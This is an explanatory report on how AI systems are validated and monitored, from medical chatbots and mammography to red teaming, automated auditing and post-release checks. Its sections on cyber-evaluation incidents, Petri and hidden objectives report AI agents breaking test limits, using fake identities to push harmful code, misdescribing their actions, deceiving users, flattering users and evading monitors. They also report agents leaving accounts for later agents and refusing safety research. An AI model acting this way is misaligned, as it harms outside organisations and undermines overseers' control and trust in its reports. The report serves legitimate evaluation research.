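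The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

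Part of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

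Participants also had trouble identifying the correct suggestions when they chose their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while people using the models scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A developer that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore fix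 the wrong problems.

The participants were reading about symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave more out. The study is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge does not automatically reach its users, but it does not measure the error rate among real patients.

### A favourable trial in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as part of a screening programme, with good results. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

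ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed a 44% lower reading workload for the radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so more detection is not always better. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

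The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance.

ecancer went further and reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The rates do differ by 12%, but they correspond to only about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The standard error on that difference of 11 is about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the AI group's screening caught a larger share of cancers. Its sensitivity was higher than the control group's 73.8% (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. However, sensitivity also rises if screening finds more harmless cancers.

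Similar screening programmes have good reason to consider the AI, since in the trial it saved radiologists' time with no sign of more missed cancers. The trial probably went better than the Oxford study partly because the software works directly from the image, so a patient cannot leave out an important detail. Its users are also trained to judge what it marks.

### Self-driving cars on public roads

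Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has the largest record of observed real-world use covered here. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive without a death to match human drivers. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

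| Data up to | Miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with an airbag deployment | Crashes with any injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | About 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The figures are stable partly because each row includes the miles in the row above. In an earlier analysis covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. By June 2026 the reductions were similar, at 93% and 86%.

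The human baseline comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and Waymo reweights it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The baseline differs greatly by city, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than the San Francisco baseline, but would have 66% fewer if compared with the Phoenix baseline.

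Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people never report. US regulators estimate that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, while Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion would still hold. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

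The baseline also doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it shows how Waymo compares with current traffic, not with a sober driver in a new car. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The results may not hold in snow, which is rare in all five areas.

Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But the analysis uses crash reports that federal rules require, Waymo's researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations, though they still depend on Waymo for the number of miles. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in these cities is strong. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the main figures combine deaths with serious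 injuries. Even together, these come to only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the baseline.

### Research questions with no answer key

Judging whether an AI agent has done good research is much harder than counting crashes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's work. The agent could not look up the answer because nobody had published it, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

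They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. For each question, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments.

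Kirgis and colleagues found the same problems in both runs. The agents misjudged what would count as publishable research, responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and did not start again when an approach failed. They also used their resources poorly and lost track of instructions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft.

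Another run of the distribution-shift question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, had most of the same faults, so the first harness is less likely to have caused them. The new agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the grading was less careful than in the MYCIN evaluation. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They also did not grade a human team's attempt under the same limits, so nobody knows what score a human team would have received for six days of work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They released the reviews so that others could check their conclusions, but could not yet release one of the two agent papers.

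Even so, the scores are so low that they would probably still be low with a somewhat more lenient reviewer. They suggest that benchmarks of well-defined engineering tasks do not predict whether an agent can manage a whole research project. But they don't show how much AI progress depends on such projects, and developers may gain a lot from agents that only do the engineering.

### Results for models that are already out of date

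Developers often object that field studies describe old models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, but when they published in August 2026, they were already planning to repeat the work with its successor, Opus 5. Newer models may do better in both settings, and neither study can give a current failure rate.

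The objection is weaker when models already have the knowledge they need. The models in the Oxford study named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone, so more medical knowledge could add little. To do better with users, a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its answers more clearly. It might well do so, but a higher exam score would not show that it does.

Organisations also keep using old systems. In August 2025, more than 100 were still using the first version of Epic's model, four years after Wong and colleagues criticised it and three years after Epic released a replacement, so the 2021 study was still relevant to their patients.

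Some of the delay is avoidable. The Oxford researchers collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The scenarios, scoring rules and correct answers already exist, so a developer could repeat the study before releasing a new model, at a trivial cost for a large company. Shadow evaluations need new unpublished papers and days of experts' time, but evaluators can reuse the method.

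Other delays are unavoidable because the outcome itself takes time to appear. Interval cancers, for example, can take two years. If a supplier updates its mammography software in the meantime, a screening programme could run the new version alongside the one from the trial, without showing the new version's results to radiologists, and compare the two on the same images. That would show whether the new version detects at least as many cancers with no more false alarms, but not how radiologists respond to its marks, so a large change could still require another trial.

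## How do checkers look for failures that nobody specified?

Benchmarks and field trials measure failures that the evaluator has already defined. A hospital can count missed sepsis cases because it knows what a missed case looks like, but it may never think to check whether its triage tool moves patients down the queue when they apologise for wasting the doctor's time. To find a fault like that, someone has to search for failures without a complete list of what to look for.

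### Red teaming

Red teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Spring and Bawa reserve the term for safety and security evaluation by third parties, but developers also run their own red teams.

The search usually goes in rounds. The team chooses a harm, such as the triage tool telling a patient with a heart attack to wait. It writes situations that might cause the harm, tests the tool on them, scores the results and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the tool handles 50 descriptions of heart attacks correctly but comes close to a mistake on one, in which the patient blames a heavy lunch. The team writes 50 variations on that description, changing the meal, the patient's age and the wording. The tool tells six of these patients to wait, so the team starts the next round from those six descriptions.

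The six errors prove that the fault exists, but not how common it is, because the team picked cases it expected to be hard. If a red team finds no errors, that shows only that these people, with the time and access they had, did not find a fault. The rule of three can't give a maximum failure rate here, because a red team chooses its cases by judgement, not at random.

A longer search can reverse the result. If AISI's experts had stopped after five hours instead of six, they would have reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Checkers' expertise also affects which failures they look for. A cardiologist knows that some heart attacks feel like indigestion, while a security specialist is more likely to wonder what happens when a patient uploads a doctored file. Readers can't judge a report of no failures unless it states who searched, for how long, with what access and what they tried.

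Testers can also mistake a model that was blocked for one that is safe. A model may fail at a dangerous task only because a tool in the test setup is broken, which a determined user would soon fix. Refusals cause a similar problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the test provides less evidence about those two.

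### Automated auditing

Long test conversations take people hours to set up and read, so developers now use AI models to do much of the searching. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for this, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", which describes a situation to try.
2. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and invents the documents and tool results that the tested model receives. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
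3. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores, rewrites the instruction and runs it again.

One seed instruction is set in a hospital. The auditor, posing as an administrator, asks the model to review a complicated case. The files include a memo revealing that managers shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments, and the model can switch off the monitoring. The researcher wants to know whether the model switches it off before recommending a costly but effective treatment.

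Anthropic first ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each tested model received 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of instructions that try to provoke a given behaviour.

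The judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour, and it also misses subtle misconduct. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. The auditor can also cause false alarms. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so a model that reported was only following a hint. In other cases the behaviour was real, but the scenario may have caused it. Some models tried to report a company for putting clean water into the sea, although the documents stated that this was harmless. Anthropic suspects that they were partly playing along with a story about a cover-up. It advises researchers to read a sample of transcripts before relying on the judge.

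Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger set of 181 instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, the filter and more realistic instructions together led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which models showed signs of recognising a test. But the changes also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower score for unprompted action may therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunity. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and Grok 4 stood out for acting without instructions and then misdescribing what it had done.

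Anthropic's own models did well on Petri, a test that Anthropic built. This is a reason for caution, although the test used judges from three companies. In May 2026 Anthropic handed control of its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation organisation, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). According to Anthropic, version 3.0 can run a model with the instructions and surrounding software that its real users have, and it connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

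Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor code, tool definitions and system instructions from actual use. The audits' "realism win rate", which measures how hard they are to tell from real work, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal how badly its Claude Mythos 5 model could behave in a security test. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Automated auditing makes it easy to try many versions of a scenario, but people still have to think of most scenarios.

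### A planted objective

Checkers can test how well a search works by hiding a known fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

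Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, holding conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective, and analyzing its internals. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective.

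The result supports giving auditors more access, but four teams are too few to show how much difference access makes. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped. The training data may have made the task unusually easy, because it contained documents that described the biases outright. An accidental fault would probably leave no such description. The teams also didn't examine a normal model for comparison, so the exercise can't show how often they would report a fault that wasn't there.

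### Examining a model's internals

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, so some of the teams used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a small number of "features" from a very large set. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "flattery". They can also turn a feature up or down to test whether it affects the model's output or is merely correlated with it.

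Looking at which labelled features are active inside a model can give an auditor a lead when conversations with the model have produced none. It can also help check what the model says about itself. But the labels are interpretations, and a feature labelled "simulation" may be active because the model is treating its surroundings as simulated or because it has just read the word.

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 shows the value and the weakness of using a model's written reasoning as evidence. The model had attacked real computer systems during a test in which Anthropic's prompt told it that it had no internet access. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and in July 2026 Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's statements alone.

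Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's activations suggested that it was less confident internally than some of its statements implied, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak. Restarting the model, which tested only its behaviour, did more to undermine the July account.

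### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification relies on proof instead of search. A proof covers every input in a given range, including inputs that no red team would try.

Suppose two sensors supply readings a and b, and a unit in a network calculates max(0, 2a − b). It doubles the first reading, subtracts the second and replaces any negative result with zero. The first reading always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest output comes from the smallest a and the largest b:

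2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2

The highest comes from the largest a and the smallest b:

2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8

Both results are positive, so replacing negatives with zero does not change them, and the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the specification requires an output below 2, these two sums prove that the unit meets it for infinitely many pairs of readings.

The method becomes less precise as units combine. Suppose the output of a second unit, max(0, a + b), lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and is subtracted from the output of the first. The two ranges alone would allow any result from −0.5 to 0.5. But both units receive the same readings, so the result is a − 2b, which stays between −0.3 and 0.3. If the specification requires a result below 0.4, the network meets it, but a verifier who uses only the ranges cannot prove it.

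An exact method has to consider whether each unit's total is negative or positive. With 50 undecided units, there can be 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or more than a thousand trillion. Good software rules out large groups of combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. One was that, within set ranges of distance and speed, a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers, but they usually prove something narrow, for example that tiny changes to one particular picture cannot change its label. In 2026 this is still far from a proof about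 the general behaviour of a leading language model, which is vastly larger.

Even with faster computers, a verifier would need a mathematical description of the permitted inputs and of an acceptable output. For the aircraft, these are ranges of numbers and a short list of possible advisories. No one can write an equivalent formula for "gives sound advice", because soundness depends on medical facts, on the patient and on what the patient left out. A second AI model could score the advice, and in principle someone could prove that the score never falls below 8 out of 10. But the second model could give bad advice a high score, so the proof would not show that the advice is right.

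A hospital can still use proof for the ordinary software around a model. For instance, engineers could write a rule that sends patients to a doctor whenever their recorded oxygen level is below a set limit, whatever the model recommends, and then prove that the software always applies the rule.

### Tests that reached outside organisations

Evaluators test whether an agent could help criminals break into computer networks by asking it to attack a simulated one, often with some of the agent's safeguards switched off. In 2026, several of these tests affected real organisations. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, other developers began to check their own records.

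Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets, but Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the test environment had a live internet connection. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

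In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

Other developers had trouble with Irregular, the same testing company. OpenAI's models also reached the public internet during one of its tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). ITPro, which published Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, has also linked an incident involving Meta to Irregular's misconfigurations.

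AISI's case was different because it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

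| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not reliable failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence, since they averaged only about nine runs each. Some tasks were also faulty because their instructions ruled out the only intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty tasks don't fully explain the violations.

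AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since decided to make evaluators justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer controls on network connections, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

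Anthropic paused its outside security evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which it resumed them. Evaluators should:

- run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access unless the test needs it, and verify the seal before every evaluation
- have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins
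- confirm that the task has a solution
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions that may turn out to be false
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of this is ordinary laboratory practice, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Monitoring is a less certain protection. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a system that reviews a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the AI reviewer to the same conclusion.

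Tighter containment may also make an agent appear less dangerous than it is, because the agent is tested without the internet access a real attacker would have. An evaluator can copy some websites and software into the sealed environment, but that takes work, and the copy will be incomplete.

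## What must be checked after release?

A validation result applies to one version of a system under the test conditions, and both can change within weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after adding it to ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Test results can also go out of date even if nobody changes the model. A hospital may reword its triage tool's instructions, or install new records software that sends temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Nurses may learn that the word "severe" gets a patient seen sooner and start typing it for everyone. The patients may change too, as they did when COVID-19 arrived and alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose sharply. Engineers call gradual change of this kind drift. Drift rarely causes an error message, because the tool still answers as fast as before, but with more wrong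 answers.

### Monitoring step by step

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the triage tool, which marks 12,000 patients a week as able to wait. The group could monitor it in six steps:

1. Choose indicators. The main one is the share of these 12,000 patients who in fact needed a doctor sooner. Doctors may take days to establish that, so the group also tracks quicker signs, such as how often nurses overrule the tool.
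2. Set a baseline. When the group ran the tool silently before launch, 1% of the patients it marked as able to wait needed a doctor sooner.
3. Sample real use. Each week a program picks 200 of the 12,000 patients at random, because staff who chose cases themselves would tend to choose memorable ones.
4. Have people review the sample. Doctors judge from the records how urgent each case was. The program mixes in some patients the tool marked as urgent, so that the doctors can't guess its answer.
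5. Set thresholds for action. The group decides in advance that six missed cases in a week's sample will start an investigation, and names the person who can switch the tool off.
6. Keep the ability to roll back. The group stores the previous version with its instructions and settings, and staff practise working without the tool.

A lower threshold catches a rise in missed cases sooner but causes more false alarms. At the baseline rate, a sample contains two missed cases on average, and chance alone produces six or more in under 2% of weeks, or about one false alarm a year. But if the true rate doubles to 2%, each week's sample has only a 21% chance of reaching six. The group would take nearly five weeks on average to notice, with about 120 extra missed cases each week. A threshold of four would cut the average delay to under two weeks but raise the number of false alarms to about seven a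 year. A larger sample would reduce both the delay and the false alarms but take more of the doctors' time.

Rolling back to an earlier version is not always possible. A supplier may have retired the old version, and a developer that has published a model for download can't recall the copies. Rolling back also won't help if the problem comes from a change in the patients rather than in the model.

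NIST's main work on this subject is the report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). It sorts monitoring into six categories, which can help an organisation notice indicators it has left out. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | Question | What the hospitals might track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missed cases |
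| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow answers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often nurses overrule it |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Uploaded files with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Gaps in the required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Longer waits for some groups of patients |

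Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their report catalogues problems but does not offer a method. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, on topics ranging from field studies to incident monitoring. They had trouble detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered infrastructure and hiring qualified staff. The report does not settle who should monitor a system, how often, or how much of the work people should check by hand.

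### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score a model's answers during training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

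The update generally did well on OpenAI's own test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

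The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it judged the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data used to reward the model in training. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the test whether or not its answers were good.

Monitoring after the release worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

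OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. It had not expected this update to matter much and had not announced it proactively, so it promised to announce subtle updates in future.

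Testers' unease deserves some weight, but one case can't show how much. OpenAI did not report how often its testers feel that an update is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it.

### Approving changes in advance

OpenAI decided for itself whether the update was good enough, and it could overrule its testers. Makers of medical devices in the US have less freedom, because they may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a product. This is awkward for software they expect to retrain. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises certain future changes as part of the original marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and again in August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a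 Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For the triage tool, a plan might allow retraining on recent patients every six months. Each new version could be used only if it reached 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on 5,000 unseen cases and its sensitivity did not fall by more than two points in any age group. Extending the tool to another use, such as triage of children, would require a new application.

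The manufacturer has to account for the margin of error when choosing such limits. If only 100 patients in an age group need a doctor at once, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a two-point fall could easily be due to chance.

These plans suit products that have a narrow task and faults the manufacturer can foresee. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have passed the checks in a similar plan written early that year, because the plan would have relied on the tests OpenAI had at the time.

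### Rare failures and staged release

If a system is used one billion times a week, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 1,000 times a week. Ruling out a higher failure rate before release would take three million trials without a failure. For many kinds of failure, nobody will run that many trials, so developers learn the true rate only from use.

Even then, random sampling will rarely find such failures. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a week would find one about every two years. They need a filter that picks out suspicious conversations. Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of the billion, including 800 of the 1,000 failures. Reviewers who read 10,000 flagged conversations a week would then find about 80 failures a week.

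Developers who read only the flagged conversations would know little about what the filter misses. If they also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing wrong, there could still be up to 300,000 failures a week among the rest, by the rule of three. A developer can therefore have a long list of confirmed failures but only a very loose upper limit on the total.

A staged release limits the harm from problems the developer has not yet found. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users and expands it only if the indicators stay within set limits. If a system has a billion uses a week and 1% of them go to the new version for a week, a one-in-a-million failure should happen about ten times in those 10 million uses. If the first stage covers 0.1% of uses for one day, the chance of at least one such failure is only about 13%. Choosing the users at random makes the old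 and new versions easier to compare, since a holiday or a big news story then affects both alike.

This approach is good at catching crashes, sudden rises in refusals and other faults that appear quickly and annoy people, but poor at catching emotional dependence, which may take months to develop, or attacks by criminals who need time to study the new version. It can also miss faults that users enjoy. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, and its results pointed towards a wider release. Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the system, such as thousands of job applicants sending employers almost the same letter.

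### When many institutions rely on one model

Suppose a qualified woman applies for five jobs, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the five programs make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. If the employers all use the same program and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none could detect the difference by monitoring its own results.

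Checking one model with another from a different supplier helps less than one might expect, because the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, but it still makes the second model a weaker check on the first.

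During the pandemic, alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped across a group of 24 hospitals, so hospitals that might have compared their results had the same problem at the same time. The GPT-4o update likewise changed, within two days, the advice that people in many countries were getting.

Rare faults can be easier to detect when many hospitals use the same system. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year will see about five cases, perhaps too few to recognise a pattern. A hundred such hospitals would see about 500, and the supplier could correct the fault for all of them at once. But this works only if the hospitals report their cases and someone combines the reports.

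### Reporting incidents

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage and on reports that people choose to submit. They show what can go wrong, and a hospital could search them for ideas about what to test. But they miss incidents that no outsider hears about. Nobody can calculate failure rates from them either, because developers seldom publish how often people use a system for a particular purpose. A rise in entries may mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them or that journalists have become more interested.

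Aviation has better arrangements for reporting accidents and near misses. US airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, of any accident. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The authorities also know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accident rates.

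AI developers could copy much of this, including the protection for people who report their own mistakes. But bad advice from a chatbot is harder to notice than a plane crash, and AI developers decide for themselves which behaviour counts as an incident, while the aviation industry agrees on what counts as a crash. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about it but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting described in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged another case, an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had made it public.

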